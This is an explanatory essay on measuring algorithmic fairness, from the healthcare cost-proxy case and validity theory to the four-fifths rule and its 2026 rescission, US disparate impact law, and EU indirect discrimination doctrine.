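Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients. That share was still far below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which a working algorithm has to predict from earlier insurance claims.

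The original algorithm could easily have passed an ordinary fairness audit. At the median risk score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a score meant roughly the same cost for both. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients. Demographic parity would have required lowering their selection rate relative to that of white patients, even though black patients were much sicker.

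A programme can even pass every group metric in the loan table while reaching a smaller share of the black patients who need it. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 white and 1,000 black patients, of whom 100 white and 150 black patients have complex needs. All 100 white patients with complex needs have high costs, but only 100 of the 150 black patients do, because the other 50 struggle to get care. Nobody else has high costs. The programme takes 80 high-cost patients from each group. If the outcome is high cost, the groups have equal base rates, and the programme satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. If the outcome is need, the programme reaches 80% of white patients with complex needs and 53% of black patients with complex needs.

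Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity and use the care programme to illustrate several of them. The table illustrates the rest with the hospital's data.

| Kind of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
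| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Only partly, because laboratory results show a gap that costs hide |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up some other construct? | Yes, it picks up unequal access, which differs by race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model left out? | Not equally well, since patients with the same predicted cost differ in health by race |
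| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | Weakly, since black patients had 58% more chronic conditions but only 12% higher costs |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker black patients miss out on extra care |

Convergent validity can mislead if both measures have the same fault. Two cost-based scores would probably agree well with each other, and COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that predict arrests.

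A poor target variable can also make extra data harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to arrest. But that person is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

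Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. A team should leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is related to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. The team can calculate the input's relation to the recorded outcome, but the true outcome has usually not been recorded, so someone has to judge that relation from knowledge of how the police operate in that city.

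### What it means to belong to a group

Someone also has to decide who belongs to the group G. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as black if they identified as black in hospital records, and as white only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. This suited their comparison, but they note that it prevented them from studying people with several identities. Jacobs and Wallach recommend self-reports where possible, and warn that inferring race or gender from other data is likely to cause harm even when well intended.

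In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a deeper objection, arguing that sex and race are not traits an analyst can switch while everything else stays the same. They object to the kind of causal model that counterfactual fairness requires. In a diagram of such a model, arrows run from causes to effects. Analysts assume that the model is modular, meaning that they can change the causal relationship one arrow represents without disturbing the others.

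The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose overall because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these diagrams, draws one arrow directly from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst might imagine that everyone applies to the mathematics department, and compare admissions with every form marked "male" to admissions with every form marked "female".

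Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to illustrate their objection to this. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If the diagram is modular, every Catholic could start attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic means or any of its other effects. That is absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such a relation constitutive. August, for instance, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of it. The argument concerns the social category and not each member, so Catholics who skip Mass are not counterexamples.

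In the same way, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in our society. If an analyst strips away these expectations, only a bodily feature remains, and rejecting someone for that would be arbitrary or mean but would not be the distinctive wrong of sex discrimination. To use a counterfactual metric, an analyst must therefore first decide what changes along with a person's sex. If a woman's career goals and everything else about her stay fixed, the test leaves out much of what it is to be a woman in that society. If they all change, it is hard to say how the man in the comparison is the same person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would start with a diagram of what makes up the category, then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

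Pearl had earlier answered other critics of modularity by saying that a model can represent a change nobody could make in practice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the difficulty is not practical. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves something that is no longer water, so its behaviour doesn't tell us how water would behave.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, defended causal models a few months before Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's paper. In one of their examples, an experiment shows clinicians two patient profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups. They accept that few aspects of a complex concept are this easy to change, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. They also see a warning sign if ethnic origin influences nearly everything in the causal diagram, because an algorithmic fix would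 then cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

The two sides seem closer in practice than in theory. Changing a name shows whether clinicians react to the name, which is worth knowing even if, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold, it does not isolate the effect of race. Claims about how a person's whole life would have gone in another group are much harder to defend. Counterfactual fairness is probably safest where a feature's link to the group is incidental, as with the drivers who happened to prefer red cars.

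### What a model leaves out

A team can choose its target and groups well and still define the system too narrowly. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, so it is a mistake to call software fair on its own. The paper describes five forms of this mistake, which it calls traps.

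The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that produces the decision. A vendor might guarantee that its risk tool keeps racial disparities below some limit, but the guarantee fails if judges follow the tool only in some cases. In the care programme, an audit of the algorithm alone would have left out the doctors, so it could not have shown that their judgement did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

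The portability trap is reusing a system in a setting it does not suit. An employer who wrongly lets someone through a résumé screen wastes an interview, but wrongly labelling a defendant as dangerous may keep that person in jail. The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, and comparing outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

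Selbst and colleagues describe a ripple effect trap, in which designers ignore how a tool changes the people around it. For example, a risk score used in sentencing estimates the chance of future crimes, so it may lead judges to give more weight to preventing those crimes than to rehabilitation. Selbst and colleagues also describe a solutionism trap, in which designers never ask whether the problem needs software.

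The main remedy for the framing trap in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" is to include at least one social element, such as the judge, inside the boundary of the system that a team designs and tests. The paper acknowledges that nobody can include everything. One drawback is that a tool fitted closely to one court will be harder to use in another.

Some critics conclude that people should not try to put values into formulas. In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) argue that such formulas can be useful if their designers keep examining their own choices, and they offer four values to guide designers.

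Value fidelity means that the model reflects the value as people in that setting understand it. For example, a team that believes in equal social standing can't achieve it by equalising a statistic. Accuracy applies to the data, the proxies for things that can't be observed, and the assumptions, as well as the predictions. Fish and Stark expect a simple model that people can understand to serve these purposes better than a complicated one.

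Value legibility requires a team to include any effect it knows to be morally important, or deal with it another way. This is difficult in the care programme because even a count of chronic conditions may miss a patient who has never managed to see a doctor, so the hospital might have to look for such people outside its records. Value contestation means that people can challenge the judgements built into the model, including what counts as a crime or a race, and that designers recognise they are taking sides too.

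Fish and Stark want the people most affected to represent themselves in the design, and the team to ask whether it should build a model at all before it starts. A team can use these values to decide what to examine, but not to decide when the model is good enough.

### Language models

Fairness is harder to measure in a language model than in a lender's system, which only approves or rejects loan applicants. A chatbot responds to almost any request, such as explaining a diagnosis or drafting a job reference. Its developers know little about its users, and there is often no recorded outcome to compare.

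*Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) builds on a four-step procedure from earlier work by Chouldechova, Wallach and others. A team first states a concern, such as unfairness in the job references that a model writes. It then defines the concern precisely and breaks it into parts, works out how to score each part, and scores a set of outputs. Truong and colleagues think that researchers often skip the definition and go straight to scoring.

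For the definition they apply Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's principle of equal prospects to generated text. Let b be the harm or benefit, s the morally arbitrary factors and d the morally decisive factors, which can justify different treatment. The principle then requires, for every level of d and any two groups s and s′,

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit. Say that a chatbot explains test results, and b is how useful the explanation is to the user. If numeracy is a decisive factor, the chatbot may give people who struggle with numbers fewer percentages and more examples. Two people with equal numeracy should get equally useful answers, whatever their sex or dialect. A test that required identical text for everyone would count the helpful adjustment as unfair.

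Truong and colleagues give literacy and having a paid subscription as examples of possible decisive factors. Many people would accept that subscribers get better holiday plans, but fewer would accept that they get better warnings about a dangerous drug. The framework leaves such choices to discussion with experts and affected communities, and mainly serves to make them explicit.

Existing tests are much narrower. Some count how often a model links "engineer" with "he" or "she", others change a pronoun in the request and compare the answers, and others search for words on a list of offensive terms. Changing a pronoun shows whether the model reacts to it, but, as with names on patient profiles, this covers only a small part of how gender might affect a long conversation.

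The scoring needs checking too, especially when another language model does it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to these automated judges. If the judge has the same stereotypes as the model it is scoring, their agreement proves little. Some bias benchmarks also rely on coreference, such as whether "she" and "the doctor" refer to the same person, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) finds that even this is a contested construct.

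### From a diagnosis to a criterion

Social analysis can lead to a practical correction. The maker of the care algorithm repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions. The company and the researchers then tried a new target variable that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness metric in the training.

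Later researchers have tried to do this kind of check with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool, AEquity, which compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets using only 1,024 patients. Somebody still has to propose the candidate targets and explain how each relates to need.

Getting from there to a single formula is harder. Two people who agree on the programme's purpose can test which target serves it better. But if one wants to prevent emergencies and the other wants to manage chronic illness, they disagree about the purpose itself, and the data can only show them the results of each choice, including a black share of 21.0% or 26.7%. Jacobs and Wallach argue that most disputes about fairness definitions are of this second kind, and that arguing them in mathematical terms hides the choice from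 the people it affects most. The two kinds of dispute overlap somewhat because, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge, values also affect how a team measures a concept it has agreed on.

A criterion for the care programme might require that, among patients with the same number of active chronic conditions, selection rates for black and white patients differ by at most two percentage points. The hospital study gives good reasons to compare these groups and to use illness instead of cost. The researchers knew the context well enough to see why cost had failed. But their data give no reason to set the tolerance at two points rather than five, and they don't show what a patient can do if the programme exceeds it.

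## US discrimination law and the four-fifths rule

The care programme passed over sick black patients although nobody had designed its algorithm to consider race. US law distinguishes this kind of discrimination from deliberate exclusion. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as refusing to hire women as police officers. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma and certain test scores, which excluded far more black workers than white ones, and it could not show that either requirement had much to do with the work.

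An algorithm can lead to either kind of claim. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) presents a paper by Edwin Eboigbe that sorts cases by cause. A discriminatory rule that someone wrote into the code falls under disparate treatment, and a pattern the system learned from skewed records falls under disparate impact. The third cause is an untested design choice, such as which outcome to predict. The law has barely developed a duty to investigate such choices. The decision to predict cost in the care programme looks like one of them.

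### The steps of a disparate impact case

Software can handle only some of the steps in a disparate impact case. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) sets out these steps, and the table applies them to the loan complaint.

| Step | Who must show it in court | What it might involve for the loan complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | The person suing | Comparing Group B's approvals with those of a suitable population |
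| Causal link | The person suing | Tracing the gap to a practice, such as requiring a formal credit history |
| Business necessity | The bank | Showing that it needs credit histories to predict repayment |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Usually the person suing | Finding another method, such as counting repaid informal loans, that serves the bank as well |

Even the statistical step requires judgement. An analyst checking whether women are under-represented among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn could compare the ratio of women to men in the fire service with the ratio in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad. Statisticians can also disagree about which test to use. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, one side's expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other side's used a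 chi-squared test and found one.

Requiring a causal link protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a racial imbalance alone does not establish disparate impact.

What counts as business necessity varies by field. An employer may only have to show that a hiring requirement relates to its goals for the job, while a regulator may ask a lender for evidence that it chose the least discriminatory of the models that were profitable enough. An employer that proves necessity can still lose if it refuses an alternative that would meet its needs with less harm. But Raghavan and Kim write in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few cases succeed this way.

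Legal analysis is therefore most useful for settling practices, since it establishes who must justify a disparity and what happens if they can't. It partly settles who is affected, because statutes list the protected characteristics. Courts examine the context closely, but usually after the harm has happened. The doctrine does little to help engineers choose an outcome to measure, and it sets no fixed tolerance.

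### Why correcting a model can be unlawful

A bank that finds a gap might want to close it by treating the groups differently. Suppose it requires a minimum score of 620 for Group A and 600 for Group B. It would then refuse a Group A applicant with a score of 610 and approve a Group B applicant with the same score. The refused applicant could sue for disparate treatment, even though the bank meant to prevent disparate impact.

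In 1991 Congress prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Discarding test results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

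This causes trouble for computer scientists, because many of their methods for meeting a fairness metric use each person's group as an input. Raghavan and Kim report that legal scholars disagree about whether this is unlawful, but that developers of hiring tools are worried enough to avoid it. Other methods use group data only while building the model, to choose among candidate models, and ignore it when scoring applicants. Some scholars think this avoids the legal problem, though the methods are not widely used. Firms tend to use a cruder method, in which they measure the gap in selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to it, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes.

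### From a rule of thumb to a line of code

The test they want to pass is often the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. Watkins and Chen traced the rule to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the number. According to one later account of the drafters' meeting, some favoured 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%.

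That account describes a second compromise. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but the staff who would enforce the guidelines couldn't run one. The drafters therefore accepted simple division as a first check, and if an employment test passed it, nobody would need to calculate statistical significance.

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, then faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. The agencies called the rule a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies and stated that it was "not intended as a legal definition". But they did not require employers to validate a test that had no adverse impact. Validation was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay above 80%.

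The agencies gave a worked example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other three rates by the white rate gives 85%, 80% and 75%. Only the last ratio is below four-fifths, which indicates adverse impact on American Indians.

The Supreme Court called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb in 1988, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), nearly all police officers, black and white, passed a drug test, so the ratio of pass rates was well above 0.8. A federal appeals court still found the difference significant enough for the case to continue.

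The rule entered computer science mainly through *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues. Let C be the decision and X the group, with X = 1 for the majority. They defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

P(C = yes | X = 0) / P(C = yes | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen compare this definition with the federal text line by line and find that it omits most of what made the original workable.

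| | Federal guidelines (1978) | "Disparate impact" metric (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | Any decision with a good and a bad result |
| Groups compared | Each race, sex or ethnic group with the most successful group | A minority with the majority |
| Exceptions | Several, including small samples and unusual recruitment | None |
| Meaning of a low ratio | Evidence that agencies will generally take seriously | Disparate impact |

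Merging groups can hide adverse impact. Suppose that the other applicants in the agencies' example are 800 black people, 100 Hispanic people and 100 American Indians. The employer hires 50.1% of these 1,000 applicants, which is 83.5% of the white rate, so the merged comparison passes the four-fifths rule despite the adverse impact on American Indians. Comparing each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest hiring rate causes a different error, because a minority group sometimes has the highest rate.

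The result also depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. But black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected (27% versus 10%).

Software toolkits then spread the metric. Watkins and Chen found in 2022 that six of the seven fairness tools they examined suggested the 80% threshold. The hiring company pymetrics described 0.8 in its Audit-AI toolkit as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. The Aequitas toolkit applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics too, including false positive rates, which the guidelines do not mention. Two of the commercial tools served finance, although the federal fair lending regulations do not mention the rule in connection with disparate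 impact.

Several toolkits also offer the 2015 paper's "disparate impact remover", which alters the data until the ratio passes. A legal remedy would start with an inquiry into what caused the disparity. Watkins and Chen fear that firms will use a passing ratio as a certificate of compliance and skip the more expensive work of reducing discrimination.

Watkins and Chen give strong evidence of what the metric leaves out, since anyone can compare the two texts, but their evidence of harm is weaker. They say that they have no data on how the toolkits affect communities, and that it is hard to know how far the 2015 paper caused the spread. They also acknowledge that Feldman and colleagues said they had chosen the four-fifths value only for convenience of notation. They count over 600,000 downloads of the toolkits, but more than half were of Fairlearn, the only one that neither called the metric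 "disparate impact" nor suggested a threshold. One data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn still took the 80% from another toolkit.

The bank in the loan example approved 56% of Group A and 44% of Group B, so it fails the rule with a ratio of 0.79. This failure has little legal weight because the rule was written for employment. A court would probably pay more attention to statistical significance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a million, so an applicant would have good initial evidence for the first step. The bank could reach a ratio of 0.8 by approving eight more people in Group B or by refusing ten more in Group A, though the refusals would not help anyone in Group B.

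### Looking back and optimizing

Courts use these statistics to examine what happened to real applicants. A developer who uses them to build a model is instead doing what Raghavan and Kim describe as finding the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths. Once a developer optimizes for the ratio, a good ratio is much weaker evidence that the model is fair.

The developer doesn't yet know who will apply, so a model may pass the four-fifths rule on data from New York City and fail in Atlanta, or fail in New York a few years later. The developer also chooses the test data, and can raise a group's measured selection rate by adding well-qualified members of that group. If the test is for statistical significance instead, a smaller dataset makes it easier to pass. Neither change to the test data affects what happens to actual applicants.

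It can even be unclear who counts as an applicant. Some platforms search their users' profiles and recommend the ten best matches to a recruiter, though none of those people applied for the job. The platform could compare its ten choices with all its users, with users in the same industry, or only with qualified users, and each comparison may give a different ratio.

Another problem is that most models produce scores, and a ratio calculated at one cut-off describes only one way of using them. Suppose a hiring tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 40 men and 36 women score above 60. With a cut-off of 60, the ratio is 0.9. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, and the ratio is 0.33.

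Industrial psychologists have long checked selection ratios before using a test, so checking in advance is not itself the problem. They normally look at several measures and decide whether to change the test. Automatic optimization replaces that judgement with a constraint, and the developer may never see which other models were possible or which inputs the chosen model relies on.

Raghavan and Kim would keep selection ratios in audits but add measures that a developer can calculate and a court usually can't. A developer's training data include outcomes, such as how long past employees stayed, but once a tool is in use, nobody can observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed. Audits could therefore report the model's accuracy, whether it is less accurate for some groups, and whether the same score predicts the same outcome across groups. These measures are reliable only if the recorded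 outcomes are accurate and the data resemble later applicants, so they argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later claims.

### Why simple ratios are still useful

The four-fifths ratio does not use recorded outcomes. This is its main weakness but also the best argument for using it, because biased outcomes cannot distort it. Suppose an employer has discriminated for years and then trains a model to predict its past hiring decisions. The model would score well on accuracy by reproducing the discrimination, but comparing selection rates would still reveal the gap between groups.

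A ratio can also start an inquiry when nobody has the data for a more sophisticated analysis. The employer then has to explain a difference it might otherwise have taken for granted, and has a reason to look for an equally good model with a smaller gap. A calculation that anyone can do and check is also useful to an agency with thousands of complaints and few statisticians.

Significance tests can miss large gaps in small samples and detect very small gaps in large ones. An employer that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.67, but by a chi-squared test, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, hiring rates of 50% and 49% would easily be significant, although few people would consider that gap serious. Raghavan and Kim note that courts consider both the size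 of a gap and its significance, which seems better than relying on either alone.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Computers have made the last step of a disparate impact case more practical. Researchers have found that many different models can predict about equally well on the same task while selecting groups at quite different rates. A firm can therefore train many models and compare them. Let V(m) be the value of model m to the business, V* the value of the best model, and R(m) the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest. The search is then to

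maximise R(m), subject to V(m) ≥ V* − ε

where ε is the loss of value that the firm must accept.

Suppose the bank finds a second model. In Group A, it approves 470 people who would repay and 80 who would not. In Group B, it approves 330 who would repay and 120 who would not. The bank makes 800 good loans and 200 bad ones in total, as before. But it now approves 55% of Group A and 45% of Group B, so the ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.82. If every loan is the same size, the bank would find it hard to argue that business necessity requires the old model.

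The second model is less discriminatory only by the measure used in the search. The first model satisfies equal opportunity because it approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay. The second approves about 78% of them in Group A and 83% in Group B. Someone must choose R before a computer can search, and because the metrics conflict, this choice can determine which model is selected.

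Someone must also choose ε. If it is zero, a firm can reject any alternative that costs it a dollar, but a large ε may force the firm to give up something it needs. A court can decide whether a particular loss is reasonable, but current doctrine sets no general figure. V can also be defined wrongly. If a hospital defines it as accuracy in predicting cost, the search will favour models that predict cost well and may never include models that predict illness.

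A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no alternative exists, because the firm may have tried too few models or left out useful data. A better result on test data may also not hold for new applicants. Watkins and Chen say a firm should repeat the process, reassessing each model it adopts. Firms can do this much more easily than the people suing them, who seldom have the model or its training data. A search over models also doesn't cover changes to the decision itself, such as offering a longer loan at lower interest.

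### New York City's impact ratios

New York City has required firms to calculate and publish impact ratios since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it each year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

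The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can expose the kind of harm that Crenshaw described. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of four groups: white men, white women, black men and black women. It selects 50 from each of the first three groups and 31 black women. The ratio is 0.81 for women compared with men and for black candidates compared with white ones, but 0.62 for black women compared with any of the other three groups.

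Unlike the federal guidelines, the city's law sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.62 and keep using the tool. The employer can still face a discrimination claim, because an audit under the law gives no immunity.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

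The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A few employers have published ratios under the law, but these ratios are poor evidence about hiring tools in general, since the employers that published them may differ from those that did not.

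### The law at the end of 2026

By 2024 nine federal agencies had agreed that discrimination law applied to automated systems. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) mentions EEOC advice on how hiring software could cause disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump reversed this policy with an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and made enforcing it a low priority for agencies.

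Agencies then began to remove the doctrine from their own rules. The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights regulations in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July. It will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional (Ma, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). The change may mainly affect school discipline, since black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled.

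In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also gave up disparate impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, made a similar decision, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The FTC argued that these claims exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second argument has some force when a firm sets different cut-offs by race to reach a target ratio. It is much weaker when a firm replaces a bad target variable, as the maker of the care algorithm did, because the new model can apply the same rule to everyone.

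On 8 December 2026 the EEOC's commissioners decided, by two votes to one, to withdraw the guidelines' standards for employee selection, and the four-fifths rule with them, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The rule has therefore lost its main federal endorsement, but toolkits that copied the 80% figure can still use it.

Disparate impact itself remains in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on employment discrimination, and only Congress can remove it. Workers can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states set out this position for residents and businesses in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which states that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes through executive orders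 or memoranda. It recommends that organisations collect data, train staff and consult the public to keep their practices fair. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the attorneys general openly oppose the administration's policy, but their position on the limits of an executive order is well supported.

Statistical evidence for a claim may become harder to obtain. On the day it rescinded the guidelines, the EEOC also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, as it had since 1966. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have misused the data to favour some groups in hiring, and that investigators can still subpoena figures when they need them. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, replies that investigators used the reports to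 decide which employers to examine.

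## European equality law and the AI Act's bias standard

The European Union (EU) has kept its ban on indirect discrimination, the counterpart to disparate impact, and has added rules on bias in AI systems. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A firm can justify an indirectly discriminatory rule much more easily than a directly discriminatory one, so it matters which kind a court finds. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that direct discrimination, unlike disparate treatment in the US, requires no intent to discriminate.

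### Pensions and police height limits

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the doctrine in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986). Bilka, a German department store chain, gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. The rule did not mention sex, but far more women than men worked part time, so the Court held that it was unlawful unless Bilka could justify it by objective factors unrelated to sex. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court required the rule to meet a real business need and to be appropriate and necessary for meeting it. It left the German courts to decide whether the rule passed this test, because national courts usually apply EU law to the facts.

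*Kalliri* (2017) concerned a Greek law that required applicants to police school to be at least 1.70 metres tall. Birketts' *Indirect discrimination* (2017) reports that Maria-Eleni Kalliri was two centimetres too short. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 106/17* (2017) states that such a limit may be unlawful discrimination against women, even though it is the same for both sexes. A state may want an effective police force, but police tasks such as directing traffic and helping citizens do not clearly require much physical force, and fitness does not necessarily depend on height. EUbusiness reports that the Court suggested a test of physical ability would achieve the same aim with less disadvantage to women.

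### The four elements of a claim

Weerts and colleagues divide a discrimination case into four elements. The table applies them to *Kalliri* and to the loan complaint, on the assumption that Groups A and B differ in ethnic origin.

| Element | Police height limit | Loan complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Protected ground | Sex | Ethnic origin |
| Area covered by EU law | Employment | Goods and services |
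| Particular disadvantage | The limit excludes far more women than men | The bank approves 44% of Group B and 56% of Group A |
| Objective justification | Doubtful, since a fitness test would do less harm | The bank must show that it needs formal credit histories to avoid bad loans |

A decision can be directly discriminatory without mentioning a protected ground, if it relies on something inseparable from that ground. The Court treats discrimination against pregnant women as direct sex discrimination for this reason. But when a lender made extra identity checks on customers born outside the EU, the Court did not regard country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin. It is therefore hard to predict how the Court would classify a hiring tool Amazon once developed that marked down graduates of women's colleges.

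Evidence of disadvantage doesn't have to be statistical. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the facial recognition in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, held in an interim judgment that her experience and published research on such software were together enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, so the university had to prove it had not discriminated.

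The test in the fourth element is proportionality, which requires the rule to be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If a less discriminatory method would achieve the aim, the defendant must use it. The Dutch tax authority, for example, looked for childcare benefit fraud with a model that gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The data protection authority found this discriminatory. Nationality was somewhat relevant to eligibility, but the tax authority could have used a more precise factor, such as whether an applicant from outside the EU had a valid residence permit.

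Firms may also cite accuracy as a justification. Weerts and colleagues warn that accuracy on test data proves little when the recorded outcomes are biased, and that applicants can rarely check the figure.

### Whom the law leaves out

The EU equality directives, which member states must write into national law, protect more grounds in employment than in goods and services. In employment they cover racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex, so they do not protect older loan applicants whom a bank's system disadvantages, although national law may. The directives do not protect low income in any area. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list of grounds, including property and social origin, but it mainly binds public bodies when they apply EU law.

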